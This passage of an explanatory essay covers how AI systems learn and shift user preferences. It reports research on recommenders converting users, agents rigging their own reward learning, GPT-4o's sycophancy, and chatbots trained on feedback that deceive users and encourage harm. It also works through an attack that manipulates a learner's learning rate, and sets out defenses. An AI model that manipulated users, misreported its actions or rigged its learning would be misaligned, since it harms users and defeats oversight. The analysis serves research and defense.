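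OpenAI revises the document often, but the revisions don't necessarily follow public opinion closely. The August 2026 update clarified how models should interact with teenagers and respond to false premises, removed guidance for older models, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Most of these changes concern how the product works. OpenAI invites public discussion of the document and promises to update it using feedback and lessons from users around the world, but it decides which feedback to act on. The people who use its products or write to it are also not a representative sample of the public.

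Anthropic has made larger changes less often. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the company introduced a constitution for its model Claude in 2023. Anthropic published a rewritten version on 21 January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving away from a simple list of rules and wanted to teach the model how to think as well as what to do.

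In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank external reviewers for their feedback and list several Claude models among the authors. This creates a small feedback loop, because Claude models help write a document that plays a large part in training their successors. An analysis in Lawfare observes that the constitution seems to invite public review, but leaves open whether reviewers will have any real authority to amend it.

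### The case for slow revision, and the case against

Published rules let outsiders check whether a model behaves as its developer promised. If the rules changed every month, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a change in the model's behavior broke the rules or followed a revision. Slow revision also gives people time to argue about a change before it reaches millions of users, and it keeps passing reactions to the news out of the rules.

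Waiting between updates can reduce accuracy only slightly. In the invented population, where opinion moves by a point a year, a developer who revised the rules annually would never be more than one point out of date. Even a gap of five points may make no difference, because rules don't have to match an average. A fall in support for same-sex marriage from 71% to 65% gives a developer no obvious reason to change how a model treats a married gay couple.

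In the lock-in model, λ₁ represents how strongly the AI system learns from its users. A system that updates slowly learns less from them, so it also repeats less of their own opinion back to them as apparently independent evidence.

A model that learns little from its users keeps the values of whoever wrote its rules. Rules that reflected American opinion in 1972 would have treated a ban on interracial marriage as a respectable position, and each year of delay in revising them would have harmed interracial couples. The people who write today's rules are mostly employees of a few companies. Even if they deliberate carefully, they may share blind spots that slow revision would preserve.

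Much of the change in public opinion comes from young people who form different views from their elders, and on some questions people change their views more before age 30 than after. If young people form their views partly in conversation with a model that reflects an older generation's values, the replacement of older generations by younger ones could change public opinion less than it used to. None of these studies tested this. The effect would be hard to notice, because surveys would show stable opinion and the developer would conclude that the rules didn't need revising.

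Developers can reduce this risk by measuring opinion more often than they change the rules. They could survey a representative sample every year, record how much each person uses AI, and compare heavy users with light users. If light users' views are changing while heavy users' are not, the model may be partly causing the apparent stability, and the developer should revise the rules sooner than planned. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups differ in other ways, and it will become harder as fewer people avoid AI altogether.

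## When the AI influences the preferences it learns

An AI system that advises people or chooses what they see can change the preferences it is trying to learn, whereas a Kalman filter treats those preferences as unaffected by the system measuring them. If a recommender system shows someone a hundred videos about sailing, that person may come to love sailing, and their viewing history will look much the same as if they had loved it all along. The developer then has to decide whether the system should serve the person's earlier preferences or their current ones, and more accurate estimates can't settle that.

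### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues study this problem with dynamic-reward Markov decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. It lists the possible situations, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that has the highest expected total score.

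The dynamic-reward version adds the person's cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs and moods that affect how they judge the system's actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

In the main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would become a believer if the system showed him one. At each step, the system either shows him a conspiracy theory or does nothing. If it does nothing, he stays as he was originally or goes back to being so. The two versions of Bob score the actions as follows:

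| | Showing a conspiracy theory | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob still dislikes them, and each later one scores 100. Over two steps the total is 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps it is 100, compared with 30. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and record him as satisfied.

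Original Bob never wants to see this material, even if he becomes a believer, while the believer always wants to see it. No policy is best for both, so Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

They also argue that mathematics alone can't resolve the ambiguity. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants more nudges in future. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would still want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, and no rule that uses only the scores can do both.

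### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give such a system. The table shows what the system would do with Bob under each one, if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories and the system acts for at least three steps. It also covers Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate it once he became one.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Bob | Derek |
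|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
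| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's at each step, with no planning ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version the designer considers correct | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version, each of which can veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

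Two of the objectives leave both men alone, but they would also leave Diana on the couch.

**Real-time reward** is based on the idea that each moment should be judged by the preferences the person has at the time. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants when they click. Carroll and colleagues prove that the problem in Bob's case is a general one. If a system can permanently switch someone to new preferences that allow a higher average score, real-time reward will favour the switch once the system plans far enough ahead.

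Planning over a shorter horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets more engagement at first but later leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead will keep choosing it, while one that looks further ahead can take the later disillusionment into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also lets a system benefit from manipulation that takes time to work.

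The motive for **final reward** is reasonable, since people often understand an experience better in hindsight. Standard RLHF resembles it because raters judge an answer after reading it. But this objective gives a system even more freedom to manipulate people. If the system shows Bob just one conspiracy theory, the resulting Bob awards 100 points, compared with 10 if the system had done nothing, and the objective doesn't count original Bob's objection.

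Under **initial reward**, the system gains nothing by winning Bob over. But if he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he loses interest, it will show him more conspiracy theories to bring him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in and warn that regular retraining may not end it, because a user whom the system has kept in one state may confirm the old preferences. Initial reward can also change a person's preferences. Derek loses his ambition because the system serves it, and the system then keeps him writing poetry that he hates.

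**ParetoUD** allows a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about scores it at least as high as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. A language tutor could pass this test if both the beginner and the fluent speaker would welcome the lessons. Conspiracy theories fail it because original Bob scores each one 110 points lower than doing nothing.

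Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and in many situations it is the only option that does. Preferences a person may never hold can also rule out an action. If a system could make Bob believe a conspiracy theory, the preferences he would then have count against showing him an article that debunks it now, even if the system never converts him. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no other action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

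### What the learning rate has to do with it

Carroll and colleagues don't discuss learning rates, but their objectives and examples suggest that a developer who chooses a rate is partly choosing whom the system should serve. With a rate of 1, the learner adopts whatever the user wants now, so a system that plans ahead with it is in effect pursuing real-time reward. With a rate of 0, the learner keeps its first estimate forever, which amounts to pursuing initial reward.

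Rates in between give a mixture, which Bob's scores can illustrate. Suppose the system starts with original Bob's scores as its estimate. After each step, it moves that estimate toward the current Bob's scores by a fraction equal to the learning rate. When it plans, it scores each future step using the estimate it will have by then. The table gives the shortest plan for which converting Bob scores higher than doing nothing.

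| Learning rate | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.62 | 4 |
| 0.095 | 21 |
| 0 | Never pays |

Slow updating therefore weakens the incentive to manipulate, because changing Bob takes longer to improve the system's own scores. A system that plans only ten steps ahead would convert him if it updated at the volatile user's rate of 0.62, but not at the calm user's rate of 0.095.

But an AI system can also influence people without planning to, because they get used to it. Imagine a user who wants 300-word answers from an assistant that starts with 100. At each step, the assistant moves toward the user by a fraction a of the gap between them, and the user moves toward the assistant by 5% of it. The two eventually meet at

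(a × 300 + 0.05 × 100) / (a + 0.05)

The slower the assistant learns, the more the user has to adapt. When the assistant updates at a rate of 0.62, it and the user settle at 285 words, close to what the user originally wanted. At a rate of 0.095 they settle at 231, and if the assistant never updates, the user comes down to 100.

The two calculations support opposite conclusions about how fast a system should learn. If a system plans ahead and earns its reward from satisfied users, there is a case for slowing its learning. If it only responds to requests, slow learning makes its first guess influence the user more. Developers could also address the first danger directly by not rewarding the system for changing its users, and keep the learning rate for its original purpose of separating real changes in preference from noise.

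### Rigging the learning process

An AI system can also influence what it learns without changing anyone's preferences, for instance by choosing whom to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses systems that learn what to aim for while they are already pursuing it. In its example, a child who will become either a banker or a doctor asks one parent which to be, and the parent's answer becomes the child's goal. A child who aims to be a banker earns a reward of 10, and one who aims to be a doctor earns 1, because banking is the easier goal to satisfy.

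Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who wants as much reward as possible will ask the mother. The child learns nothing from the answer and has in effect chosen a goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process "riggable".

The condition that rules out rigging concerns averages. For each policy, take every course that events might follow, multiply its probability by the reward function the system would learn from it, and add up the results. The process is unriggable if

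Σ P(history | policy) × (reward function learned from that history)

is the same for every policy, from any point onward. The system may still expect to learn something, but it can't expect its own choices to push the result in a particular direction. In the example, asking the mother gives the banker's reward function and asking the father gives the doctor's, so the condition fails.

A system that can rig its learning will even accept a penalty to do so. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. But the penalty is a loss under both goals, so the child has wasted a point whichever career is right.

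Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents in a small grid, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and the parents in two more. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them. Without asking, it could treat the two careers as equally likely and go for the money, with an expected score of 4.9. It scored −0.1 by the correct standard, the doctor's, when it could have scored 0.9. An assistant with similar incentives might avoid asking its user a question if the likely answer would make its job harder.

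An agent can still gain by influencing an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent's goal is a win for White or for Black in a game of chess. The agent will play White after heads and Black after tails, and normally its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that its goal is for its own side to lose. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the averages don't change, but the agent will swap them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. To exclude this, Armstrong and colleagues define a stricter condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the system can discover but not alter. The child's process would meet this condition if the parents were certain to agree.

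To see what the conditions require in practice, suppose half of an assistant's users want short answers and half want long ones. If the assistant asks neutrally, they answer truthfully. If it asks "You'd like me to keep this short, wouldn't you?", 95% of the first group and 65% of the second say yes. An assistant that takes these answers at face value will conclude that 80% of its users want short answers, so it can manipulate the result through its wording. An assistant that uses Bayes' rule to account for the wording will instead raise its probability that a user wants short answers from 50% to 59% after a yes, and lower it to 12.5% after a no. On average the probability stays at 50%, so the assistant can't expect to shift its estimate by asking a leading question.

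This correction works only if the question changes what people say but not what they want. If the assistant has changed what they want, even a perfectly accurate learner will learn the new preference. Armstrong and colleagues propose that the system aim for whatever it would have learned if it had followed some fixed default policy. They compare this to telling a system to maximize the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The idea resembles natural shifts reward, and both are difficult to apply because nobody can observe what a user would have wanted without the system.

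They also concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. Correcting an assistant in use modifies its learning process in this way, so developers can reduce the opportunities for rigging but probably can't remove them all.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI changed how it trained GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the result within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't.

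The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

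OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI did not yet have a specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. That reaction was much the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem, so it was weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

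Earlier the same week, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

Measuring long-term satisfaction would help with flattery that users enjoy today and resent next month, as they do clickbait, but it would not help in Bob's case. Once he believes the conspiracy theories, he is satisfied for as long as the system keeps showing them to him, so the measure would count his conversion as a success. OpenAI's accounts show that a company can train a model on a misleading signal, test it with a similar one and release it to a service that 500 million people were using each week. They don't show that the update changed anyone's lasting preferences.

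### Training on users' feedback

A few months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced a much more extreme version of the problem in simulations, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, a small chatbot that its developers had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, let it talk to more users, and repeated the process.

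Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage simulated therapy clients who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told users that their booking had gone through. The simulation that most resembles Bob's case involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot left out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. Because the simulation made them enjoy it, they gave the chatbot better ratings.

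The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy clients reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these clients from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse than before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who monitored only average behaviour would have missed the problem.

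The researchers tried two obvious remedies, and neither worked well. They mixed in conventional safety data, up to 75% of the total in some runs, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of making them instead.

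The simulated users gave bad feedback because the researchers had designed them to, so the results can't show how often real people would. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users is enough, which their 2% experiment supports. Most of the simulations also concern users whose ratings are a poor guide to their interests, so they provide less evidence about whether a chatbot could lastingly change what people want.

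Later work has looked for the causes of sycophancy in real training data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. In the dataset where people favored agreement most, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%. In the dataset where they favored it least, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right. The researchers conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement.

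However, even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, to a first approximation, training increases agreement whenever agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the others. The size of the increase depends on how hard the developer optimizes. In RLHF, a constant τ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If agreeing answers score g points more than the rest, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(g/τ).

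If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a lead of 0.2 points. With τ at 0.1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 7.4, so a model that used to agree half the time now agrees 88% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but a slight bias among raters can still become a strong bias in a model.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. In the example, the penalty would be 0.2 points. A developer who applied it to all agreement would also penalize answers that agree with users who are right, so the system would first need some way to judge whether the user is right.

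Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect after training, when a model has information about its user. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversations also raised it, even when they came from a different person, while long neutral texts lowered it slightly. The users were invented and each model gave only one reply, so the study can't show how months of inappropriate agreement would affect real people.

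Personal assistants need a profile of their user to notice when the user changes. But if the profile also makes an assistant more likely to endorse what the user already thinks, it may delay the changes it is supposed to help detect. To reduce this risk, an assistant could use the profile for matters of taste, such as the length of an answer, and ignore it when the user asks whether something is true.

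### Should AI openly help shape preferences?

Most of these researchers want to limit influence, but in *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran argue that developers should accept it and govern it openly. People form many of their preferences by acting, using tools and dealing with others, so an assistant they use every day will affect what they want, whatever its designers intend. Societies also shape preferences on purpose, as when schools teach fairness and self-control or health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking.

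Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI system should try to improve people's well-being within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: the system should not set people's short-term wants against their deeper commitments.
- Reflective endorsement: people should approve, looking back, of how things went.
- Bounded influence: the system may change preferences only so far and so fast, compared with a baseline.
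- Epistemic integrity: it should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment: the less certain it is about what people want, the more it should keep their options open.

Bob and Diana's scores alone give no reason to treat them differently, but the constraint on factual beliefs does. Conspiracy theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana. The constraint applies only to factual beliefs, though, so it doesn't help when a system makes someone more ambitious or less religious.

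Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward. Both rely on the person's judgment at the end, and by then Bob approves of his conversion. This constraint therefore can't detect successful manipulation, so the other four constraints have to protect against it.

Bounded influence is the constraint most like a learning rate, but it limits how fast the user may change instead of how fast the system may learn. Kanwal and Tran compare the user's expected preferences at each step with those expected under a baseline policy. They set one limit on the gap at any step and another on the sum of the gaps over all steps.

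The limit on each gap is meant to control how fast preferences change, but as written it controls only how far they are from the baseline. With a limit of 2 units, a system could move someone from 2 units below the baseline to 2 units above it in a single step. A limit on speed would have to apply to the change in the gap from one step to the next. The sum has a problem too, because it counts a lasting change again at every step. A shift of 1 unit on the first day uses up 50 units of the budget in 50 days, even if the system has no further influence.

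A deeper objection is that somebody has to choose the baseline and the limits, and Kanwal and Tran leave both open. They suggest that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor rather than no help at all. They also admit that a baseline without intervention is a poor standard when people's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. The company that sells the system would probably make these choices. Carroll and colleagues warn that economic incentives often conflict with users' well-being, and a company could claim that whatever keeps people using its product empowers them.

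Kanwal and Tran could answer that companies already make such choices without telling anyone, and that a published limit at least gives outsiders something to check. They are right that developers can't avoid influencing people, but that doesn't mean developers should aim for particular changes in what users value. The proposal is also still a sketch, with no experiments to support it. Until someone can measure influence reliably, the limits seem more useful than the permission to shape preferences.

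A developer can measure how much an assistant's adaptation changes preferences across a group of users, though hardly for individuals. The developer could give a random sample of consenting users a version that doesn't adapt to them, and regularly ask both these users and those with the adaptive version to rate the same preferences. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between people, about 3,500 users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 points. This difference would show how much of the users' drift comes from adaptation, but not any influence that the two versions share. The developer could then exclude the drift caused by adaptation when estimating how volatile people's preferences are, so that the assistant doesn't learn faster in response to changes it caused.

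## A worked attack on the volatility estimate

If a learner estimates volatility and stochasticity from its observations, anyone who can influence those observations can also influence its learning rate. An assistant that learns faster because of changes it caused is one example of this weakness. A Kalman filter with fixed values for volatility and stochasticity doesn't have it.

### Five signals with three different effects

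This example is a calculation, not an experiment. An assistant estimates that its user wants answers of 600 words. Individual requests vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 100 words. We treat 100 words as one unit, so stochasticity is 1. Volatility is 0.01, as for the calm user. Five requests for 1,000 words then arrive in a row. The table shows how the final estimate depends on what the assistant had inferred beforehand.

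| Inferred volatility | Inferred stochasticity | Learning rate | Share of the gap closed | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.095 | 39% | 757 words |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 99% | 997 words |
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.02 | 9.5% | 638 words |

An attacker gets from the first row to the second by sending five requests for around 490 words, then five for around 710, and continuing to alternate. The learner's volatility estimate rises because the user's preference appears to change a lot. The requests average 600 words, so someone checking them for a push toward long answers would find nothing. The attack also works after a delay. If each ordinary request afterwards removes a tenth of the excess volatility, the estimate is still about 0.11 after 22 of them, and five requests for 1,000 words then close 80% of the gap.

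In the third row, the attacker has sent requests for either 110 or 1,090 words in random order, so the learner now treats each request as weak evidence of the user's preference. An attacker who has already moved the estimate can use this to keep it there. The real user would need 35 corrections to move it halfway back, compared with about 7 before the attack.

The table holds volatility and stochasticity constant while the five signals arrive. A learner that keeps estimating volatility is easier to move, because five surprises in the same direction are evidence of change. With its volatility learning rate set to 0.1, the volatile Kalman filter would close 52% of the gap in the first row instead of 39%.

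### Why the order matters

Let D be the difference between one observation and the next. If the learner's assumptions hold, then on average

D² = v + 2s

D × (the next D) = −s

The second average is negative because a stray observation produces a jump away from the true value and then a jump back. A real change produces no jump back. Adding twice the second average to the first leaves v, so a learner can estimate volatility from these two averages.

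When the requests come in runs of five, they swing by 2.2 units once every five observations, and the next step doesn't reverse the swing. The swings therefore add 2.2² / 5, or about 1, to the volatility estimate and nothing to stochasticity. When requests fall 4.9 units above or below the average in random order, they add 48 to the average of D² and −24 to the average product. This leaves the volatility estimate unchanged and raises stochasticity by 24. Strict alternation between high and low reverses every jump, so it looks even less like a change in preferences.

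Piray and Daw use this correlation to separate the two variances, and it works well when nobody is choosing the order of the observations. A learner that estimates only volatility is no safer, because the contradictory requests would make it update faster.

### Who could do this

A user has little reason to attack their own personal assistant, but many companies train one model on feedback from all their users. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user, with no access beyond prompts and votes, could plant false claims in such a model for everyone after a few hundred interactions. The researchers used simulated feedback and seven-billion-parameter models, and did not test a live service. Their attack also changed what the models said, not how fast they learned. Still, the result undermines the usual assurance that one person's votes have little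 effect on a model trained on feedback from many users.

A group of raters could distort the volatility estimate more than a single rater could if they all changed their ratings in the same weeks. An outside party could do the same with fake or hijacked accounts, perhaps to make a competitor's system follow false trends.

The AI system could also inflate the volatility estimate. If an assistant gives very short answers for a week and very long ones the next, its user will ask for longer answers and then for shorter ones, and the record will make the user's preference look volatile. This can happen without the system planning it. If its reward is higher when it can move its estimate of the user's preferences toward whatever is easy to satisfy, training may reinforce behavior that keeps the learning rate high. This would be another way to rig a learning process. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware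 detection, warns of a related risk when a system labels its own training data, because poisoned examples can make it reinforce its own mistakes.

### Evidence from people

None of the studies discussed here attacked an explicit volatility estimate in a value learner. The animal experiments that Piray and Daw reinterpreted come close to showing the basic effect, because the pattern of earlier surprises changed how fast the animals learned later. However, nobody was trying to exploit the animals.

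In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built an attacker to steer people toward a target square. People chose repeatedly between two squares, and some choices earned a small reward. The attacker had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but could decide when. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people, then used reinforcement learning to train the attacker against that network. When 157 new people faced the attacker, they picked its target square 70% of the time.

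In simulations, the attacker began with a series of rewards on the target square. Once the person kept choosing the target, the attacker placed the other square's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so those rewards went unseen. As in the worked example, the attacker controlled only the timing of rewards. But the people saw different evidence about the two squares, whereas an attack on volatility works even if the learner sees everything. The method also led a simulated learner with no volatility estimate to choose the target 73% of the time, so the result doesn't depend on volatility.

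However, the attack has to be tailored to the learner it targets. The attacker trained on human choices drew the simulated learner to the target only 55% of the time, and the attacker trained on the simulated learner drew the network that imitated people to it 58% of the time. A company that publishes its exact update rule therefore makes an attack easier.

In a second task, people pressed a key when they saw a common symbol and held back when they saw a rare one. Everyone saw the same mix of symbols, and changing only the order raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7. However, the task tests attention more than learning.

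The third task is more like the two-stage attack. People invested money with a partner, who received three times the amount and decided how much to return. An attacker trained to maximize its own earnings returned a lot at first to gain trust, then much less. The early rounds changed how people interpreted the later ones.

George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small neural networks to behavior in the first two tasks in *Attractor Inversion*. In the squares task, the attacker changed how people responded to unrewarded choices but had no significant effect on their responses to rewarded ones. This suggests that an attacker can change how people react to evidence as well as what they believe. People's behavior before the attack accounted for about 36% of the variation in how much the attacker changed their behavior, so a developer might be able to tell in advance which learners need protection.

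### Evidence from poisoned data

Engineers who run classifiers on a continuous stream of data often add a drift detector, which signals when the data have changed enough to require a new classifier. The signal works like a learning rate that jumps to 1. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) tests whether false data can fool these detectors.

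They corrupted 12 streams in two ways. In one, they gave wrong labels to 5% to 25% of the examples, chosen at random. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 batches of 250 false examples that were consistent with one another. They argue that isolated errors mainly hinder adaptation to real change (the third row of the table), while consistent batches can also trigger adaptation to a change that never happened (the second row).

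With five standard detectors, accuracy often came close to random guessing at the higher rates of isolated errors, and it eventually fell below random guessing with the consistent batches. Even 100 batches make up only about 2.5% of the shortest streams, so consistent false data did more damage than ten times as much false data in the form of isolated errors.

This is the closest match to the worked example, though the streams contained data like sensor readings and network traffic instead of preferences. The researchers also measured the classifier's accuracy, which doesn't show how often the detectors raised false alarms. Their own detector, which learns what normal data look like and filters out suspicious examples, held up much better. They add that a learner that treats all new data as an attack can't adapt to anything, a difficulty that affects every defense.

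### Limiting the learning rate

The simplest defense is to cap the learning rate. With a cap of 0.2, five signals close at most 67% of the gap, however volatile the user appears. The cap doesn't affect the calm user, whose rate is already lower. But for a user whose volatility really is 1, it triples the mean squared error, from 0.62 to 1.89. An attacker can also still close 99% of the gap by sending 21 signals.

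Contradictory signals require a floor on the update rate, because a ceiling doesn't protect against them. With a minimum rate of 0.05, five honest corrections close 23% of the gap instead of 9.5%. But the floor increases the error for people whose requests really are that noisy, from 0.50 to 0.73 at a stochasticity of 25.

### A strong prior on volatility

A developer can instead make the volatility estimate hard to move. Suppose the learner starts with an estimate of 0.01 and weights it as if it came from 200 observations. Twenty hostile requests that imply a volatility of 1 would then raise the estimate to only 0.10.

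This helps less than one might expect, because the learning rate scales roughly with the square root of volatility. At a volatility of 0.10, five signals still close 79% of the gap. A prior worth 2,000 observations reduces that to about 50%, but the estimate then hardly responds to real changes in volatility. If a user's volatility rose to 1, the estimate would still be only 0.1 after 200 requests, and the error would be about twice what it should be.

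A prior is most useful when it comes from many earlier users, as the crab-fishing experiment suggested. An attacker then has to corrupt many accounts to change it, but if the attack succeeds, every new user starts with the corrupted prior.

### Separate estimates for each source

If one rater's judgments swing back and forth while nine others stay steady, public opinion probably hasn't changed. A learner that keeps a separate volatility estimate for each source can discount that rater without changing its learning rate for the others.

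People seem able to do something like this. In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, players saw the true odds of each outcome on a pie chart while an adviser with better information held up a card recommending a choice. The players had to judge how far to trust the adviser separately from the odds.

The main drawback of this defense is that it needs more data. If a learner needs about 40 observations to judge the volatility of one source, it needs about 400 for ten. The defense also fails if one person controls many of the sources, and it can penalize the first raters to reflect a real change in opinion, because they look just like raters who are making one up. A personal assistant has only one user, but it could still compare that user's requests with their edits and ratings.

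### Confirmation before large updates

An assistant could refuse to make a large update until the same signal appears in a separate session or the user confirms it. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for steering a language model toward a user's preferences, does something similar. It averages the evidence from a user's conversations because single pieces of feedback are noisy. One strange session then has little effect once there are many others. But if the average gives all sessions equal weight, it also responds more and more slowly to real changes.

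Many drift detectors reduce the delay by using two levels of alarm. The system starts training a replacement on recent data after a warning, then switches to it after a later signal. An assistant could likewise prepare for long answers after the second request and switch to them after the fourth.

Confirming changes takes time, and users may start to approve every question without reading it. An attacker who has taken over an account can just say yes. Attackers can also avoid the check by making small changes. If the assistant asks only about changes of more than 100 words a week, an attacker can raise the length by 90 words a week and get from 600 to 1,000 in five weeks. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) showed that common detectors can miss real drift entirely if it follows certain patterns.

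### Evidence the system cannot influence

None of these defenses helps much if the assistant itself is producing the signals. In that case, developers need evidence the assistant can't influence, such as surveys of people who don't use it.

User ratings of the system's own answers don't qualify. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude and found that users rated conversations with the potential to disempower them more favorably than average. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, so the study can't show that the disempowering parts caused the higher ratings.

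*CharacterFlywheel* reports that models trained to predict users' reactions were too easy to exploit as a direct training target. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and often gave none when the model asked a clarifying question. The predictions were kept only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. This lost some information from the most plentiful source of feedback, but training could no longer push the model directly toward flattering goodbyes.

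Independent evidence is also scarce. If the calm user normally provides one observation a day but the learner relies on one independent survey answer a month, the learner's uncertainty just after each answer is 0.42 instead of 0.095. The learner should probably use everyday signals to estimate the preference and reserve independent evidence for setting volatility, which usually needs revising less often.

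### Why slow learning is not safe either

Some preferences drift, though a developer worried about manipulation might assume that they hardly do. At the rate of drift Chen and colleagues found for English prompts on Chatbot Arena, if a learner ignored voters' rising standards for a year, its estimate of how often they reject both answers would be about 18 percentage points too low.

Slow learning doesn't even prevent manipulation, because whoever provides the early evidence keeps an advantage. In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the two-square experiment on language models, using planets instead of squares and again assigning 25 rewards to each. The models are now old, but the pattern is useful.

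| Model | Chose the target without an attacker | With an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

GPT-3.5 was the most willing to switch after an unrewarded choice and resisted the attacker best. The other three rarely switched once they had settled on a planet, so the attacker only had to steer them to its target early. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in many other ways, but the results show that a low learning rate doesn't guarantee safety.

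### The off-switch game

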